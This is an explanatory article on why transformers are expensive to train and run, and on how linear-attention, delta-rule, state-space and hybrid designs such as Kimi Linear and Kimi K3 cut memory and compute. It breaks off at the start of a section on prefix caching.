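# Cheaper AI through new architectures, and the energy efficiency of brains and data centres

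## What makes a transformer expensive to train and run?

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all of today's leading AI models, including the large language models that power chatbots and software agents. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. One well-known weakness is that part of the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of the text's length. Several research programmes therefore aim to change or replace the design so that models cost less to train and run. Their supporters often cite the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as proof that intelligence can use far less energy.

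How much a new design could save depends on what makes a transformer expensive. Arithmetic and memory both cost money, and their shares of the total change with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

### Tokens, parameters and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026) gives the example of "tokenization", which might become "token" and "ization". English averages about 0.75 words per token, according to *KV Cache Sizing*, a technical guide from the storage company MinIO, so 64,000 tokens make roughly a 200-page book. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width.

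The model multiplies these vectors by numbers called parameters. The parameters are arranged in a stack of layers that have the same structure but different values. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs an altered version of each. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and software picks one token as the next piece of text.

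Training sets the model's parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. Inference is running the trained model with its parameters fixed.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, serves as a worked example here because its dimensions are public, though it is well behind the current state of the art. It has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. It is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters to process every token.

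### Inside one layer

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token on its own.

Attention starts by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices of parameters, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value is the content that the token can pass on. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A high score means a good match. The layer divides each score by the square root of the key's length *d*, which keeps the scores in a range where training works well, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

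weight of token *i* = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In "Ana lent Tom her key because he had lost his", the query for "he" can strongly match the key for "Tom", which adds information about Tom to the vector for "he". Every layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices. These are called attention heads, and Llama 3 70B has 64 per layer. A fourth matrix combines their outputs.

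The feed-forward block lengthens each token's vector (to 28,672 numbers in the example), applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the model's width. Both parts of the layer add their output to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it, which makes deep stacks easier to train. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts 56 billion of the model's 70 billion parameters in the feed-forward blocks, 12 billion in the attention matrices and 2 billion in the vocabulary tables.

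Attention replaced an older design, the recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one token to the next and so has to process a training text in order. Attention can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips built for parallel multiplication. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that for a text of *n* tokens and a width of *d*, the work of an attention layer grows as n² × d and that of a recurrent layer as n × d². Attention therefore also needs less computation whenever the text is shorter than the width, as single sentences nearly always were at the time. A prompt of several hundred thousand tokens is far longer than the width, so attention needs more.

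Many recent models also change the feed-forward block. A mixture of experts replaces the single block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so only a small fraction of the model's parameters are active at a time. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and GLM-5 with 744 billion, 40 billion of them active. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but memory must hold all of them because the next token may need any of the experts. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) therefore describes the technique as helping training but making inference harder.

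### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so one pass through the model, which generates one token, takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter.

Training takes three times as much computation per token. After the forward pass comes a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One finds the effect of the layer's parameters on the error, and the other finds the effect of the layer's inputs so that the calculation can continue into the layer below. That adds 4 FLOPs per parameter, for a total of 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this rule to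 estimate training compute, and it remains the standard shortcut. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it gives 420 billion FLOPs per training token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train on 15 trillion tokens.

The shortcut leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, because that step multiplies vectors with one another and involves no parameters. For each token of context, a layer spends about 2 × width FLOPs on the dot products and another 2 × width on the weighted sum of values. The extra cost of processing one token is therefore

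4 × layers × width × context length.

In the example, this comes to 2.6 million FLOPs for every token of context. All the other work takes 140 billion FLOPs per token, however long the text is.

| Tokens of context | Attention, FLOPs per token | Compared with all other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 billion | under 4% |
| 53,000 | 140 billion | equal |
| 128,000 | 336 billion | 2.4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 trillion | about 19 times |

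Published versions of this calculation differ slightly. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the break-even point at eight times the width, about 64,000 tokens here, because it assumes a larger feed-forward block. Kaplan and colleagues use a factor of 2 where the formula above uses 4. A factor of 2 is right for the average over a whole text, since tokens near the start have few earlier tokens to attend to, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, halves its figure for attention computation for this reason. The table gives figures for a single token that comes after a text of the stated length. Summed over a complete text, attention takes as much computation as everything else when the text is about 107,000 tokens long, and about nine times as much when it is a million tokens long.

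Replacing attention therefore saves little arithmetic on short texts but a great deal on long ones. If a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on passages of 4,096 tokens, as in the textbook's example, even a replacement that needed no arithmetic would reduce the total by less than 4%. For the millionth token of a long document, it would reduce the total by about 95%.

Mixture of experts lowers the break-even point because it reduces feed-forward computation and leaves attention unchanged. A model with the same depth and width but only 17 billion active parameters would reach it at about 13,000 tokens. The case for more efficient attention has thus become stronger, both because texts have grown longer and because the rest of the model now needs less compute.

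### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Arithmetic is often not the main cost at inference. A language model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, called decode, because each new token depends on those before it.

Without some form of storage, the model would have to process the entire text again for every token it writes. It therefore keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. Each token adds

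2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 8 key-value heads of size 128 and stores each number in 2 bytes, so a token takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. This is already an economy. The model's 64 query heads share keys and values in groups of eight, an arrangement known as grouped-query attention, and without it the cache would be eight times as large. Even so, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the cache for a single text of 128K tokens at 42.9 GB, next to 140 GB for the model's parameters. At around 430,000 tokens the cache would outgrow the model.

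The size of the parameters and cache matters because the processor has to fetch them from the memory beside it before it can calculate. In prefill, the processor uses each parameter it fetches for thousands of prompt tokens, but in decode for a single user it uses each one for only one token, doing 2 FLOPs for every 2 bytes fetched. Google's TPU v5e chip could do about 240 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch a single byte, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*. Sixteen of these chips need about 11 milliseconds to read the 140 GB of parameters and about 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so their arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

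Newer hardware has made the imbalance worse. Ma and Patterson note that NVIDIA's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move in and out of memory, rose 17-fold. *PAT* (2025), a paper on faster decoding, puts the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth at 139 FLOPs per byte for NVIDIA's older V100 and 312 for its B200. Splitting the model over more chips helps only up to a point, because the chips have to wait for messages from one another. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the maximum speed at which a dense transformer can generate text rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would raise that speed by about 26%.

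The main remedy is batching, in which the server processes many users' requests together and reads the parameters once for all of them. The sixteen chips have a total of 256 GB of memory, enough for the model and the caches of 43 users with 8,000 tokens each. By the figures in How To Scale Your Model, a step that reads the full memory takes 19 milliseconds and produces 43 tokens. The server therefore produces about 24 times as many tokens per second as it would for one user alone, while each user waits less than twice as long for a token. At about 240 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic for the parameters takes as long as reading them.

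Batching helps much less with the KV cache, because each user has a different text. Requests that begin with the same instructions are an exception, which PAT exploits. For 240 users with 32,000 tokens each, the caches would fill 1.3 terabytes even at 1 byte per number, compared with 70 GB for the parameters. With that many users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters once the average text exceeds about 1,800 tokens. The break-even point for arithmetic alone was 53,000 tokens. On a busy server, the memory argument for replacing attention therefore applies to texts of ordinary length, and much of the interest in new designs comes from the resources that decoding uses.

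### Power and energy

Fetching data takes energy as well as time. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. The absolute values come from older chips, but the gap has not closed.

A joule is a unit of energy. Power is the rate of energy use, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills list energy in watt-hours. One watt-hour is the energy used in an hour at a power of one watt, or 3,600 joules. A brain that runs at 20 watts uses 480 watt-hours in a day.

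Public comparisons of AI with the brain often confuse power with energy. Patel and Singh cite 1,287 megawatt-hours for the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, which is an amount of energy. Spread over a month, it would mean an average power of 1.8 megawatts, and over a year about 0.15 megawatts. Comparing it with the brain's "20 watts" is meaningless without saying how long the brain runs and what it gets done in that time. Similarly, in computing, FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOPs per second measure a chip's speed.

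### What "non-transformer" can mean

Developers apply labels such as "non-transformer" and "post-transformer" to designs that have little in common. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, sorts the alternatives to standard attention into several overlapping families. Other projects go further and change how the model generates text or the hardware it runs on. The table lists the designs roughly from the smallest departure from the standard transformer to the largest.

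| Design | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed KV cache | Fewer or smaller keys and values per token | Full attention in every layer |
| Sparse attention | Each token compares itself with a selection of earlier tokens | Queries, keys, values and usually softmax |
| Hybrid model | Most layers carry the past in a memory of fixed size | Full attention in a minority of layers |
| Pure linear attention or state-space model | No layer looks back at individual tokens | Tokens, stacked layers, prediction of the next token |
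| Text diffusion | The model drafts many tokens at once and refines them | Often the transformer layers themselves |
| Brain-like computing | Sparse pulses in place of continuous numbers, memory placed beside computation | Varies, sometimes very little |

Most people would call a model with a compressed cache or sparse attention a transformer, but usage varies for hybrids. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every layer of ordinary attention, so "modified transformer" and "mostly non-transformer model" are both fair descriptions. Raschka's survey also includes MiniMax M2.5, released in the same month, which keeps plain grouped-query attention.

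Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model kept full attention in only 20 of its 80 layers, and ignore the modest computation and memory needed for whatever fills the other 60. The KV cache would shrink to about 0.08 MB per token, and attention would require as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at 214,000 tokens instead of 53,000. At a million tokens, it would still require nearly five times as much. A pure design, with no full attention, would eliminate that growth. Neither design would reduce the 56 billion parameters in the feed-forward blocks, which account for most of the arithmetic on short texts.

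Hybrids still use some full attention, so a strong result from one is not evidence that a model can do without it. A weak result from a design with no full attention also does not count against hybrids.

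## How can a model remember a long text without storing all of it?

The KV cache gives full attention accurate recall, but it grows with the length of the text. The main alternative merges all the keys and values into one matrix of fixed size. Linear attention is the simplest version of this, and most other designs with a fixed memory are closely related to it.

### From attention to a single matrix

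Suppose an attention layer drops the softmax and uses the dot products of query and keys directly as weights. The output for token *t* is then

oₜ = Σᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ

Matrix algebra allows a different order of multiplication here, because (kᵢ·qₜ)vᵢ equals (vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ. The term vᵢkᵢᵀ is an outer product, a matrix that contains every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. The query is now the same in every term of the sum and can move outside it:

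oₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

The matrix S holds everything the layer needs from the past. For each new token, the layer adds one outer product,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

and multiplies the result by the query. It can then discard the key and the value.

The softmax prevents this step because the exponential of a dot product does not split into one part for the key and another for the query with vectors of finite length. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) replaced the exponential with a simpler function applied separately to keys and queries, and kept the division by the sum of the weights. Later versions often omit both the function and the division. The paper reports generation up to 4,000 times as fast on very long sequences, but its analysis of the computation required assumes a transformer that recomputes attention for all previous tokens at each step. A KV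 cache makes that unnecessary, so the gain over a present-day transformer is much smaller. The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that, apart from the normalisation, the update matches a type of network that Schmidhuber described in the early 1990s.

Storing S instead of a KV cache saves a lot of memory. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, as in Llama 3 70B, S has 16,384 entries. If every one of the model's 64 heads in each of its 80 layers had such a matrix, the matrices would take up 168 MB in total at 2 bytes per number, however long the text was. The KV cache for 128K tokens is about 256 times as large. Updating and reading S takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as full attention over a text of 128 tokens.

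### Storing two associations

A two-by-two matrix can show how this memory works and how it fails. In this example, the matrix stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5) under the key (0, 1). The two outer products add up to a matrix with the rows (3, 2) and (1, 5). Multiplying it by the query (1, 0) returns its first column, (3, 1), which is the first value. Recall is perfect because the keys are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero.

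If the second key is changed to (0.6, 0.8), it has the same length but now overlaps with the first. The rows of the matrix become (4.2, 1.6) and (4, 4), and the query (1, 0) returns (4.2, 4). This is the first value plus 0.6 times the second, and the matrix alone isn't enough to tell which part is the error.

Full attention can avoid most of this interference. If training makes the query 20 times as long, the two keys score 20 and 12 (ignoring the division by √d), and the softmax gives the first key more than 99.9% of the weight. In linear attention, a longer query increases the correct part of the answer and the error by the same factor.

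Two-dimensional keys have room for only two orthogonal directions, so a third association always interferes with the others. In general, keys of *d* numbers allow at most *d* associations without interference, so a head with a 128 × 128 matrix can hold at most 128. Schlag and colleagues tested the limit with keys of 64 numbers. They gave small networks between 20 and 600 random associations and then one key to look up. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 associations, while softmax attention had difficulty only above 500. Functions that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers raised the limit accordingly but also made the matrix larger.

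### Correcting and forgetting

Plain linear attention only ever adds. If a text first gives a meeting time as three o'clock and later moves it to five, and both statements produce the same key, the memory returns the sum of the two values. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 and Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention, first reads what the memory currently returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

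Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer computes the writing strength β, usually between 0 and 1, from the current token. For keys of length one, β = 1 replaces the old value completely and β = 0 leaves the memory as it was. If the memory already returns the right value, the difference is zero and nothing changes. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) presents this as an advantage over the additive rule.

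The delta rule reduces interference without eliminating it. In the example with overlapping keys, the memory returns (1.8, 0.6) for the second key before anything is stored under it, so the layer writes (0.2, 4.4) instead of (2, 5). The second key then returns exactly (2, 5). The first returns (3.12, 3.64), which is closer to the correct (3, 1) than it was without the delta rule but still wrong. At full writing strength, the newest association is always exact, and any errors are in the older ones.

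Schlag and colleagues compared models of about 90 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word in which lower is better. The model with the additive rule scored 33.0, the one with the delta rule 31.5 and a transformer 29.6. When they stopped resetting the memory between segments of text, the additive model failed, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta-rule model scored 29.4.

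The delta rule corrects one key at a time, so when a text changes subject, most of the old material stays in the matrix. To address this, *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate, a number α between 0 and 1 that multiplies the entire memory before each write. The layer computes α from the current token. A value near 0 clears the memory, and a value near 1 leaves the ordinary delta rule.

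Forgetting can also erase information the model needs later. With α = 0.99 at every token, a stored value loses half its strength in 69 tokens. Keeping half of it for 8,000 tokens requires an average α above 0.9999. Yang and colleagues measured both effects with needle tests, which hide one item in a long text and ask for it at the end. They compared DeltaNet, which uses only the delta rule, with Mamba-2, which has a forget gate and additive writing, and with a model that combines the two. All three models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, in texts of 4K tokens.

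| Item to find | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in real essays, 4K tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random identifier in real essays, 4K tokens | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

With filler text, the memory has little to store, so the model without a forget gate does best. Essays fill the memory with other material, so forgetting helps. The combined model is the best compromise, but its score for finding numbers in essays fell from 92.2% to 29.6% when the text doubled from 4K to 8K tokens.

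A single α fades everything in a head at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each of the key's channels its own α, so one channel can keep its contents for thousands of tokens while another clears within a sentence. The developers of the Kimi models introduced KDA in 2025, and Kimi K3 and other large models now use it. If all the channels have the same α, the rule becomes that of Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out. The writing strength β is still one number for the whole head.

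Even KDA can make a targeted correction only at the key it is currently writing to. If a text invalidates an earlier fact in different words, the new key may not match the old one. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a separate step that erases along a direction the layer computes independently. In the paper's pretraining experiments, this method outperformed the other update rules in both a dense model with 2.5 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion. In the trained model, most erasing directions were nearly orthogonal to the writing keys, which suggests that the extra step does a different job from the delta rule.

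### State-space models and RWKV

Mamba came from a different field and arrived at nearly the same formula. State-space models describe how a hidden state *h* changes over time in response to an input *x*, as engineers do for circuits and control systems. Dividing time into steps of length Δ gives the form that Mamba uses:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

The first factor is a forget gate because A is negative, which keeps the exponential between 0 and 1. B acts as the key, *x* as the value and C as the query.

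Earlier state-space models used the same A, B, C and Δ at every step, so they treated a filler word and a name alike. According to *Mamba* (2023), they were less effective on dense, discrete data such as text. Mamba introduced selectivity, in which the layer computes Δ, B and C from the current token. A large Δ makes the layer forget faster and store more of the current token, while a small Δ preserves the state and almost skips the token. Mamba-2 simplified this so that each head controls forgetting with one number per step, which suits the matrix-multiplication units of GPUs but makes the update less flexible.

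RWKV is an open-source project that also builds recurrent language models. Its seventh version, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, combines forgetting per channel with a correction that does not have to use the key of the current write. In a common notation, where I is the identity matrix and D a diagonal matrix with one forgetting factor per channel, the designs look very similar:

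| Design | Update of the memory |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(Dₜ − aₜbₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ |

### Training in chunks

Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, had to process a training text in order because their gates depended on the previous state. In the newer designs, the gates depend only on the layer's input, which is available for all tokens at once during training. The update also only multiplies the old memory and adds to it. These two changes let software regroup the calculation and process many tokens in parallel.

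The usual method cuts the text into chunks of 64 or 128 tokens. For plain linear attention, the output at position *r* of a chunk is

oᵣ = S₀qᵣ + Σᵢ (kᵢ·qᵣ)vᵢ,

where S₀ is the memory at the start of the chunk and the sum covers the chunk's tokens up to *r*. The first term accounts for all earlier chunks. The second is attention without softmax inside the chunk, and the GPU can calculate it for all positions together as a few matrix multiplications. The layer then updates S once for the entire chunk. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 128 successive updates instead of 8,192, and because the chunk size is fixed, the total work still grows in proportion to length.

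The delta rule makes this harder, because what the layer writes at each token depends on what it wrote at the tokens just before. The original algorithm of Schlag and colleagues was sequential. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, noticed that the memory is still a sum of outer products, with corrected values in place of the original ones. They found a way to compute all the corrected values in a chunk from the memory at the chunk's start and the dot products between its keys, without forming the memory matrix at every token. This made it practical to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters.

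Doing less arithmetic does not guarantee faster training. In the Gated DeltaNet paper's speed tests on an NVIDIA H100, the transformer was the fastest model on texts of 2K tokens because its attention code was highly optimised.

Chunking also doesn't help with decoding, which still produces one token at a time. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, calculate that a Mamba layer does about 2.5 FLOPs for every byte it moves during decoding, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Batching does not fix this, because every user has a separate state. One variant of Mamba-3 uses the idle arithmetic units to do up to four times as many FLOPs per decoding step as Mamba-2, with a state of the same size and in about the same time. At 1.5 billion parameters, it averaged 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on standard language tests. This is encouraging for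 such designs, though leading models are far larger.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Some tasks require a model to update a small piece of information many times without an error. The simplest is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A model can do this by storing a single number and flipping its sign at every 1. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a forget gate between 0 and 1, which can shrink a number but never flip its sign, so it does no better than guessing on such tasks. Mamba-3 allows the state to rotate. A half turn at each 1 solves parity because two half turns return the state to where it started. Lahoti and colleagues report nearly perfect scores for Mamba-3 on the arithmetic tasks they tried.

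Delta-rule models can gain the same ability by allowing a wider range of β. At β = 1 the update erases the part of the memory that lies along the key, and at β = 2 it reverses that part's sign, which is a reflection. Two different reflections in a row make a rotation. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) get both reflections from a single KDA update by letting β go up to 2 and the forgetting factors go down to −1. The delta rule then provides one reflection and the forget gate the other.

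They prove that one such layer can follow any sequence of shuffles of three or four objects, as in a shell game. One layer cannot do this for five objects if updates never enlarge the state and each head's state can take only finitely many values. Three layers are enough for any number of objects, while the known constructions for Gated DeltaNet need four.

The proofs concern what a layer can represent, but training does not always produce a layer that does so. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 shuffles and tested them on longer ones. The extended version did well with three objects and less well with four, where its accuracy fell on very long sequences. KDA with the usual ranges failed. Standard training failed completely on a group of 60 permutations of five objects, although the layer can represent the group in theory. In another experiment, single-layer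 models had to continue a repeating sound wave. At about twice the longest training length, the extended version was still accurate, while a transformer no longer followed the pattern.

The extension did not improve general language ability. At 1.3 billion parameters, the extended version averaged 54.06% on common-sense questions, compared with 54.09% for ordinary KDA. This may be because ordinary text contains few long chains of updates, or because several layers together handle the short ones well enough.

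### Exact recall

Better update rules help a model use its memory well, but they do not enlarge the matrix. The limit of 128 associations per head applies only if training arranges the keys at right angles. Keys that point in random directions overlap slightly, which causes errors in recall. With 32 such keys in a 128-dimensional space and the additive rule, the error in a recalled value is typically about half as large as the value itself. A complete model has many heads and layers and can often identify the right word from a noisy vector, so recall declines gradually instead of failing at the 129th item.

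Tests on real documents show the decline even in short texts. Yang and colleagues compared their 1.3-billion-parameter models on six tasks that require finding facts in a passage, with inputs cut to 2K tokens. The transformer answered 37.0% correctly on average, Gated DeltaNet 30.6% and Mamba-2 29.8%. On FDA, a test of extracting details from regulatory documents, the transformer scored 52.2% and Gated DeltaNet 23.7%. Gated DeltaNet still beat the transformer on common-sense reasoning, 55.3% to 52.3%, so a model can have a good average on ordinary benchmarks and be much worse at recall.

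However, Gated DeltaNet outscored the transformer on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, averaging 16.6% against 11.0%. Both scores are low, and the models were trained only on texts of 4K tokens. The transformer probably did worse because standard attention works poorly on texts longer than those in training, which is a separate problem from capacity.

Adding some attention closes most of the gap. Two versions of Gated DeltaNet with attention over a sliding window of 2K tokens averaged 39.0% and 40.1% on the six tasks, more than the transformer. But the comparison favours them, because a 2K-token window covers an entire 2K-token input. The experiments of Siems and colleagues are more informative because they used full attention in a quarter of the layers. For KDA, this raised the score on FDA from 30.4% to 64.8% and on SWDE, a test of extracting data from web pages, from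 49.6% to 64.8%. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, the score rose only from 38.2% to 42.7%, and their extended version of KDA lost about two points.

Full-attention layers can fill this role because they are the only ones with direct access to every earlier token. Their position in the stack matters as well as their number. In *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 transformers into hybrids by replacing most of their attention layers. Keeping the same number of full-attention layers but choosing them better raised the average score on RULER, a suite of long-text tests, by 2.4 points over their previous method.

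## Do models with little full attention match transformers at the largest scale?

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used models of one to three billion parameters. Some hybrids are now about a thousand times that size, and the best of them has come close to the leading models at the time. But we can't tell from its ranking how the same model would have done with full attention in every layer, and the best-matched comparison only goes up to 48 billion parameters.

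### Kimi Linear and its full-attention control

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published that comparison in October 2025 in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the version of the delta rule with a separate forgetting factor for each channel. The fourth uses multi-head latent attention, a type of full attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. A control model had latent attention in every layer, and a second hybrid had Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA. All three had the same size and training recipe, and each was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

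| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench V2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

In *Kimi Linear*, the hybrid beat the control in most comparisons, and its accuracy rose faster when both models were trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The control did better on the long-text tests LongBench V2 and Frames, and after instruction tuning it also did better on LiveBench and the coding test EvalPlus. The full results are therefore less one-sided than the abstract's claim that the hybrid won on every task by a sizeable margin.

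The result does not hold for every linear hybrid. The Gated DeltaNet version scored below the control on long texts. A version of Kimi Linear whose full-attention layers used a standard method of encoding each token's position also scored below it, averaging 51.8. The successful version gives those layers no position information and uses the KDA layers to track word order. Its advantage on long texts therefore depends on both the quality of the linear layers and how they work with the full-attention layers.

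Moonshot also trained both designs at five smaller sizes, from 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters, to estimate how their performance improves with more computing. Researchers usually summarise such a comparison with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's computing would have to grow to match the newer method's performance. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025), a commentary by a researcher whose team builds hybrids, puts the gain at 1.16 for Kimi Linear. This estimate may be slightly low, because Moonshot tuned the training settings for the control and reused them for the hybrid.

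The savings at inference depend on the length of the text. Only a quarter of the layers keep a growing KV cache, so the cache is up to 75% smaller. The two designs processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed, but the hybrid was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Zhang and colleagues also report up to 6 times the decoding throughput at a million tokens. Part of that gain comes from larger batches, which fit into memory because each user's cache is smaller.

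### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and can handle texts of a million tokens. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that compares the layouts of recent hybrids, K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear and almost the same proportion of full attention. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use latent attention. It activates 104 billion parameters for each token.

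The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third at launch on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. K3 scored 57, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that a model can be very capable with full attention in only a quarter of its layers. It is weaker evidence about how hybrids compare with transformers, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the architectures of the models ahead of K3.

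Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch announcement, lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if the server has already processed them for an earlier request, and $15 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis calculated that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per benchmark task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.32 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that uses sparse attention. These figures also depend on profit margins, model size and the number of tokens each model writes, so we can learn little from them about linear attention by itself. For example, K3 stores its parameters in a 4-bit format, which lowers the cost of decoding with any type of attention.

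Moonshot also reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. As the newsletter article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains, this is a measure of how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute. The figure covers several changes at once:

- KDA in most layers
- attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum
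- a sparser mixture of experts, with 16 of 896 experts active per token
- better data and training methods

Earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to the 2.5-fold gain. KDA gave a 1.16-fold gain in Kimi Linear, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), a technical review of the model, reports a 1.25-fold gain from attention residuals. If the gains multiply, these two changes account for a factor of 1.45, which leaves about 1.7 for the experts, data and training methods. This estimate is uncertain because the KDA figure comes from models with fewer than 2 billion active parameters and may not hold for a model with 104 billion. But these results don't suggest that linear attention produced most of the gain.

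The memory saving is easier to attribute because it follows from the number of layers. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers, or 74%, have no cache that grows with every token. How much of that saving a commercial service keeps depends on how it reuses earlier computation.

### Reusing earlier prompts

An AI agent that writes code works in many short turns. At each turn it sends the model the full history, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its commands. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache from the previous request, and if the next request begins with the same tokens, it processes only the new ones.

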